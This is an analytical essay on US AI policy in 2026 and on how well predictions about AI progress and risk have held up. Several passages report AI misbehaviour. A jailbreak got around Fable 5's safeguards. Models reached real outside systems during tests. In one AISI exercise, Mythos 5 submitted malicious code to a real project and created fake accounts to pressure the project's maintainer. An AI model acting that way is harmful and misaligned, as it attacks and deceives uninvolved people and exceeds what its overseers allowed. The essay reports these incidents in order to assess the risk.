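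The rest of the order mostly covers protecting government computers, sharing information on software flaws and prosecuting hackers. The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks in it, while Stanford researchers counted 150 requirements in Biden's order. Trump's order does not mention biological weapons, discrimination or loss of human control. The Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. But three days later Trump told national security agencies to ensure that any AI they adopted was "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", so some of the older worry about control remained.

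Critics disagreed about whether the order did too little or too much. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that officials would use a supposedly voluntary scheme to control other aspects of AI, including what models may output, and within ten days he had more reason to fear this.

### Two models withdrawn

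On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

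The department did not publish its legal basis. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein sets out the likely basis in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare. American export law covers technology as well as goods, and treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Officials can impose a control by letter, without consulting anyone. They had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

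Rozenshtein thinks this theory works best for model weights. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, because Fable runs on computers that Anthropic controls. Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the law did not already cover it.

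The two sides agree that the dispute began with a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, but they disagree about how serious it was. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had found it. Sacks said it made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak revealed only minor, known flaws. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable had produced code to exploit just one flaw, and that all eight other models it tested, including a much smaller one of its own, could do the same.

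Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong incentive to play down the danger. But the government has not published evidence against them, and Anthropic says officials at CAISI tested its safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the company's account is right, the order fits Maor's definition of an overreaction well, because it took a product away from a very large number of people to prevent something they could have done with other products still on sale. The main point in the order's favour is that officials could reverse it, and did so after 18 days.

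They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests from programmers. Rinehart quotes Lutnick's account of the terms, under which Anthropic would look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

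### Whether the United States now licenses AI models

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, which Sam Altman called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a full launch. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the delay to show that officials were making a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

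People who disagree about most AI policy agreed that the voluntary programme was not really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as an involuntary system of approval in practice. Thierer said in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the vetting was "not voluntary at all". Rinehart, who regretted the end of the administration's hands-off approach, called it "an ad hoc licensing regime".

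Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress has made the fullest case that the president now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, though he accepts that no single step created a licence. He sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, so he thinks OpenAI did not freely agree to the government's request.

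Conner (2026) returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare. Agencies had reportedly finished the framework for early access in August, but the administration had not released it. Conner complained that outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

There are reasons not to call this "licensing". The June order disclaims it, and the legal site Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully create a compulsory licence without authority from Congress. Anthropic launched Fable without anyone's permission, and what happened to it afterwards was closer to a product recall. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait.

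American developers in 2026 faced something more like a veto than an ordinary licence. Officials could use it when they chose and did not have to publish their reasons. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the requirements and can usually appeal a refusal, but these developers could do neither. For a company planning a launch, the veto had much the same effect as a licence and was harder to prepare for. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact.

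Such a veto also has political dangers. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could demand changes to what a model says about politics in return for approval. Conner imagines officials naming the Republican Party a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democrats. Neither offers evidence that anything like this has happened, but a secret framework would make it hard to find out.

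### From "hoax" to accord

By September Trump was dismissing the danger altogether. In a series of posts on 14 September he called AI warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" to damage America and his legacy. He told a technology conference by telephone that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax" and that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump grouped these fears with climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. Sacks had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated operation timed for the elections.

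Trump reasonably asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. They may believe the warnings. His posts did not address the evidence for the risk, and three months earlier his government had removed two models from the market because it thought one of them was dangerous.

Fifteen days later he brought the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House to sign an agreement on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should have:

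- Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor who checks them again.
- A committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

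The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. It followed admissions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached beyond test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. The signatories accepted that it might one day make sense to make these measures law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting companies to accept responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

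In early October Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and part of its purpose was to prevent excessive regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes as "nonbinding". The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

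Sunak's speeches in 2023 and Trump's in 2026 were poor guides to their AI policies. Sunak quoted a warning of extinction but declined to regulate. Trump called such warnings a hoax, even though his officials had used the law to pull a model from the market.

### What 2026 repeated and what it added

| Policy of 2023–24 | Nearest federal equivalent in 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments by seven companies | Voluntary accord with six companies | Adds outside auditors and board committees, with deadlines |
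| Voluntary agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Voluntary early access for up to 30 days | The NSA decides which models count, using a secret test of cyber abilities |
| Compulsory reports on models above a compute threshold | None | The duty ended in January 2025 |
| Measures on discrimination, workers and privacy in Biden's order | None in the June order or the accord | These subjects disappeared |
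| None | Export controls on two models | First use of export law to control access to an AI model |

Most of the oversight that returned was therefore voluntary and familiar. The new elements were the export controls, the secret benchmark and the leading role of an intelligence agency. Each main step followed a specific event: the June order followed Mythos, the export controls followed the Amazon report, and the accord followed the escapes from test environments.

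### The retreat as a correction

Some people think governments overreacted to a speculative danger in 2023, corrected the mistake in 2025, and returned to oversight in 2026 when they had a real security problem to solve. This reading explains well what prompted governments to act. In 2023 officials relied mostly on what experts feared, but by 2026 they were responding to things that models had done. Grady and Castro had recommended roughly this order, with rules coming after evidence.

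Waiting may also have produced a better test. Biden's reporting duty relied on a compute threshold, whereas under the June order officials measure what a model can do. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls this a "sturdier foundation" for reviewing models than Biden's order. But the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, and because it is classified, nobody outside the government can check whether it measures the right things.

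Government concerns in 2023 and 2026 differed much less than the labels "extinction" and "security" suggest. Where the 2023 texts dealt with extreme risk, they too were mostly about cybersecurity and weapons. The 2026 accord requires companies to watch for models that hack into systems nobody meant them to enter, which is closer to the fear of losing control of AI than most of what governments wrote in 2023.

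Officials in 2026 also relied on institutions that governments had created in 2023. CAISI, the renamed American institute, examined Fable's safeguards during the dispute, and Britain's institute had tested them before the launch. Other countries were still copying the idea. Germany has decided to set up an institute, which seems meant mainly for cybersecurity, according to the legal research group LawAI. Even if the retreat corrected an overreaction, the testing bodies were not part of that overreaction, since the governments that renamed them kept them and then needed them.

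### The retreat as a cause of harsher rules

The opposite reading is that governments discarded modest rules and then had to improvise harsher ones. Some of the evidence comes from executives at frontier AI companies, who told Politico in June that they found the administration's case-by-case interventions more damaging than anything Biden had proposed, as *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) recounts. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) also describes people in the industry longing for Biden-style regulation, but it relies on Politico too, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

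Executives are plainly right that the current rules are a heavier burden than the old ones, though they have an interest in making the current rules sound unbearable and may remember the old ones too fondly. The old reporting duty would have cost each company very little and could not have delayed a launch. The export controls took Anthropic's best public model off the market for more than two weeks, and OpenAI's customers waited 12 days for GPT-5.6.

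It is harder to show that repealing Biden's order caused any of this. If the order had survived, Anthropic would have had to report its safety tests to the government. But Anthropic had been working with the government for weeks before the launch, so officials already had enough information. They had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a company has to withdraw a model, and no fair procedure for deciding, but Biden's order did not contain these either.

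The export rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in May 2025 would not have helped much either. It would have given officials a clearer legal basis for controlling model weights, but Fable's customers never had the weights.

The Pentagon's feud with Anthropic, which had been going on since February, may explain part of what happened in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and Thierer thought the administration's first priority had become "taking down Anthropic". The delay to GPT-5.6 suggests that officials also had other motives, since OpenAI was not in a similar fight. But to the extent that they were acting on a grudge, a reporting rule from 2023 would not have restrained them.

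The repeal probably did more harm to how governments made rules. In 2024 the Commerce Department published its proposed reporting rule with cost estimates and invited objections. In 2026 agencies wrote a more important framework in private and did not publish it. If the earlier process had continued, officials might have used it to develop public standards for newer dangers, although Biden's order did not guarantee that.

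Only Congress could have given the government a clear power to stop dangerous releases, with limits on its use, but it passed no such law under either president. Anthropic asked for one on the day it withdrew its models, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". California's SB 1047 would have set its own public standard in 2024, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

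## Scoring the predictions of each side

One argument for the 2025 retreat was that events had already proved the worriers wrong. On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the next day. Others have since drawn the opposite conclusion from AI progress in 2026. Both sides made some forecasts specific enough to check, so their records can be compared.

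A forecast counts as right if what it described happened by its date, and wrong if it didn't. Many warnings in 2023 said only that something "could" or "might" happen, which no outcome can prove wrong. These count as undecided, as do forecasts that are not yet due. A good score suggests that a forecaster understood the technology, but someone who foresees a danger can still propose a remedy that doesn't work.

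### The British government's forecasts

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, from October 2023, contains the most checkable forecasts on the alarmed side. In it, "unlikely" means a 25% to 35% chance, "highly unlikely" means 10% to 20%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%.

Officials thought progress was unlikely to slow by 2025 and that developers would almost certainly release larger and better language models. They were right about both. They also thought open models were highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones by 2025. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces an August 2025 post in which even Sacks, who wanted more American companies to release open models, said they had only 80% to 90% of the capability of the best commercial ones.

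Officials' forecast that AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025 was right by a smaller margin. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real outside system during a test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By July, Rescorla had written in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that existing models could mount sophisticated attacks. People still choose the targets in most such cases, so hacking may not be fully automated even now.

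The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If we use the middle of each range as the probability, these four forecasts average about 0.05 ((0.3² + 0.025² + 0.15² + 0.3²) ÷ 4). That is a good score, but there were few questions and they were fairly easy, since officials mostly expected existing trends to continue.

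Other parts of the document are too vague to grade. Officials wrote that synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026, without giving a proportion or a probability. They were almost certain that unanticipated threats would appear, a prediction that would be hard to disprove. They also warned about overreaction, because "disproportionate public anxiety" might stop people from adopting a useful technology.

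The government also published a longer discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*. It predicted that rapid progress would continue for several years, because computing power, data and algorithms were all improving and a problem with one was unlikely to stop the others. It also said that AI might begin to speed up AI research, which would leave less time to prepare. Progress has since remained rapid, and AI has begun to speed up AI research. *Frontier AI* also raised the possibility of general AI agents that would do most economically valuable work better than human experts. Developers have not built these yet, and the paper had noted that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match people generally within twenty years.

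The experts who commented on the paper included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, and Arvind Narayanan, who had disputed the statement's priorities on the day it appeared. Ministers therefore had a fair account of where the technology was heading, and if some of them panicked, it was not because of their own officials' forecasts.

### Matt Clifford's two years

Clifford's remark is the most famous British prediction of 2023, and newspapers mostly misreported it. On 5 June he told TalkTV that AI could help people make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks. According to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), he said such threats could "kill many humans – not all humans", given where he expected models to be in two years. Headlines turned this into a warning that AI could kill many people within two years. The engineering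 body IET noted that Clifford later said the headlines did not reflect his views.

He was describing what models would be able to do by June 2025, not predicting deaths. When the interviewer asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he said only that the chance was "not zero". He also put computers surpassing human intelligence within two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum".

The remark would be wrong as a forecast of deaths, but whether it was right about capability is undecided. To kill many people with a biological weapon, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions, and no one has tested the whole process. Concern has grown, however. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and deepfakes among the main worries of an expert review that more than 30 countries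 support. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols.

Clifford's claim about what AI could already do was weaker. He said people could use it to create "new recipes for bio weapons", but the specialists who tested GPT-4 that spring had failed to get it to design new biochemical substances. The claim may have been true of narrower biological tools, which could design simple new proteins by then, but it was misleading in a conversation about chatbots.

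### Predictions that progress would stall

The clearest failed prediction on the sceptical side was that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was about to "hit a wall". Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, gives it as an example of irresponsible scepticism, although he himself doubts that superintelligence is imminent.

The best-known measure of progress is the "time horizon" from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Williams reports that the horizon for certain software tasks has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Doubling every seven months roughly triples the horizon in a year, while doubling every four months increases it eightfold. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic,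 working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Specialists have also guessed too low. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Within two months a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's collection contained few long tasks and the best models could already do most of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities have also become harder to measure.

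A narrower sceptical claim, that AI is weak at tasks requiring judgement, has done much better. METR recently added such tasks, and models did poorly on them. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on problems where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming, but this is harder where success is slow to confirm or difficult to define.

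### Whether the "doomer" story had failed

Sacks's argument was more careful than his opening line suggests. He wrote that the best models were clustering around similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and their products were becoming more specialised. He contrasted this with a prediction that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

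This was an accurate description of August 2025, and parts of it still hold. Anthropic examined the computer code that had led to its dispute with the government in June 2026 and found that all eight other models it tested could produce the same code. No company has built a superintelligence and left everyone else behind.

But Sacks could not show that the prediction had failed, because it was not yet due. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, places rapid self-improvement in 2027, so its absence in 2025 is weak evidence about whether it will happen. Some routes to disaster also do not need a single dominant AI. In 2023, British officials described one in which many organisations gradually hand important decisions to AI systems to save money, and then cannot easily take them back. Close competition between companies might make that more likely.

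His argument has also held up worst on self-improvement. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the non-profit METR examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the question and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

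That estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. A doubling of pace is far from the runaway process Sacks described, but it goes in the direction he said events had contradicted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

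### The first results from the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the fairest comparison, because everyone answered the same questions before knowing the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those were about how well AI would do on well-known tests, and both groups of forecasters had thought the actual results unlikely.

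| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the experts gave the four results a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%, which suggests an advantage of about 2.5 to 1 for the experts. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together would raise the ratio to about 65 to 1, but that treats the results as independent, when all four reflect the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models.

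Experts were not better forecasters in general. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were less accurate on the cost of clean hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all the scored questions, individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. People who did well on these early questions were about as worried about extinction as those who did badly. The superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk may have depended partly on expecting slow progress, but these results don't show that the experts' higher estimates were correct.

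| Forecast | Made by | Due | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress unlikely to slow | UK government, 2023 | 2025 | Right |
| Open models highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones | UK government, 2023 | 2025 | Right |
| AI unlikely to automate hacking fully | UK government, 2023 | 2025 | Right, narrowly |
| Models able to help someone kill many people | Clifford, 2023 | June 2025 | Undecided |
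| Agents that outperform experts at most valuable work might arrive | UK government, 2023 | No date | Undecided |
| Deep learning about to hit a wall | Various sceptics | Soon | Wrong |
| AI very unlikely to reach gold-medal standard in mathematics | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2025 | Wrong |
| No rapid take-off so far | Sacks, 2025 | August 2025 | Right |
| The "doomer" story has failed | Sacks, 2025 | No date | Undecided |

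The alarmed side predicted more accurately how fast AI would improve. That does not settle the dispute about extinction, because someone could foresee the progress and still be wrong about the danger.

### Attacks on real systems during tests

Some evidence about the danger of AI has come from tests that went wrong. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to AISI (2026). The institute says this caused no real-world harm.

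Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs. The institute had made this easier by deliberately leaving internet access on, which it no longer does as standard, and by switching off the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its publicly released models.

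Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why it happened. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 had the worst results, but the team found similar ones in models from other companies.

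Anthropic had already disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. The company then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. The search does not give a meaningful accident rate, because in most of those records the model had little opportunity to attack anyone.

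British officials wrote in 2023 that to take control from people, an AI system would need both a disposition to act in ways that reduce human control and enough ability to succeed against countermeasures. The July incident is some evidence of such a disposition. A model pursuing an ordinary goal deceived and attacked strangers without anyone telling it to. In 2023, GPT-4 had shown only a faint sign of this behavior, and with heavy human help. But the testers in July had asked for hacking of some kind, and the model was trying to finish an exercise rather than gain power. The incident is much weaker evidence of ability, since the attempt did no damage.

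Safeguards make the evidence from ordinary use harder to interpret. If nobody has used a public model for a devastating attack, the models may be less dangerous than people feared, the safeguards may have worked, or would-be attackers may have lacked materials or skill. In 2023 British officials judged that developers' safeguards against dangerous requests, including those about biological and chemical weapons, varied in effectiveness. People still find ways around such safeguards, as researchers did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026.

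### What three quiet years can show

No AI catastrophe had occurred by early December 2026. No one had used AI to make a weapon that killed large numbers of people, and no AI system had permanently escaped human control. How much this counts against the fears of 2023 depends on what people were predicting.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe between the end of 2023 and the end of 2100 is 5%, and is the same every year. The chance of no catastrophe in the first three of those 77 years is then 0.95 raised to the power of 3/77, or 99.8%. If the risk is instead 50% within five years, again the same every year, that chance is 0.5 raised to the power of 3/5, or 66%.

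These figures show how far an open-minded person should change their view, such as someone who in 2023 thought it equally likely that a given forecast was correct and that there was no risk at all.

| Forecast | Chance of three quiet years | Belief in the forecast afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% by 2100 | 99.8% | 49.9% |
| 50% within ten years | 81% | 45% |
| 50% within five years | 66% | 40% |
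| 90% within five years | 25% | 20% |

Three years without a disaster are therefore almost no evidence for or against the 5% forecast. They are weak evidence against a 50% risk within five years, and strong evidence only against the view that a disaster by 2028 was nearly certain. Few governments acted on a view that extreme.

The assumption that the risk is the same every year favours the sceptics. Most people who fear extinction expect the danger to come from systems much more capable than those of 2023, so they would put most of the risk in later years. If all of a 50% risk fell in the fourth and fifth years, the first three would be quiet whether or not the forecast was correct, so they would provide no evidence. However, a person who keeps moving the danger later can avoid ever being proved wrong. Someone who in 2023 forecast a 50% risk within five years should lower their estimate sharply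 if 2028 ends without a disaster.

If a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be alive to score it, so the most pessimistic predictions can only be marked wrong or left undecided. Researchers can therefore learn more from smaller events, such as a harmless attack on a software project, than from another year without a disaster, which provides almost no evidence.

### What each camp expects next

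Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, represents the most alarmed view. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help. He thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full RSI less than a year away, and that if it comes that quickly it will probably kill everyone. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that some obstacle could slow progress. He estimates that progress is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

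In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that AI is far behind the *AI 2027* scenario. He compares forecasts with records that OpenAI and Google released of how AI performs on their own work. At an 80% success rate, *AI 2027* implied that models could do tasks 111 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 114 times as long as those Google observed. Extrapolations from METR's tests implied tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

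Mowshowitz and Naam are measuring different things. A company can speed up its research by giving AI thousands of short tasks, even if it can't trust AI with a long one. Naam's ratios are also less decisive than they sound, because the forecasts grow exponentially. A factor of 111 is just under seven doublings. If real work improved as fast as METR's tests, doubling every four months, it would reach the scenario's present figure in a little over two years, or in about four years if it doubled every seven months. The more important part of Naam's case is, in effect, that real work is improving more slowly than that and the gap is growing, but this rests on only a few months of data, from June to October 2026.

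Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position between the most alarmed people and those who want to keep existing institutions unchanged. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change, which will be slower. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

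They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In one of their tests, AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them. Kapoor's team plan to repeat such tests as models improve, so this part of their view could be publicly shown to be wrong. The claim that institutions always slow AI down would be harder to test, because a delay of two years and a delay of thirty would both fit it.

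Williams shares much of this scepticism but warns against relying on it. He thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute how fast and how far AI will advance, not its direction. If sceptics are right about the speed, that may only mean governments have a few more years to prepare.

| Camp | What it expects next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Those who fear rapid self-improvement, such as Mowshowitz | AI may take over AI research by late 2027, and progress then speeds up sharply | At the end of 2027 people still direct most of the research, and the pace has not risen further |
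| Those who distrust the extrapolations, such as Naam | AI remains much worse at real work than benchmark trends imply | Companies' internal records catch up with the trends |
| Those who expect slow social change, such as Kapoor and colleagues | Capabilities rise quickly, but institutions adapt slowly and open-ended work remains difficult for AI | Experts accept research that AI agents did alone, or whole industries reorganise within a year or two |
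| Those who trust competition, such as Sacks | Several companies stay close together | One company pulls ahead by using AI to improve its models, and its lead keeps growing |

Most of these tests concern the speed of AI progress. If AI took over AI research in 2027, Mowshowitz would have been right about the timing, but we still wouldn't know whether people could control the resulting AI.

The next questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Even if he has, the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100 will remain unsettled for another seventy years.
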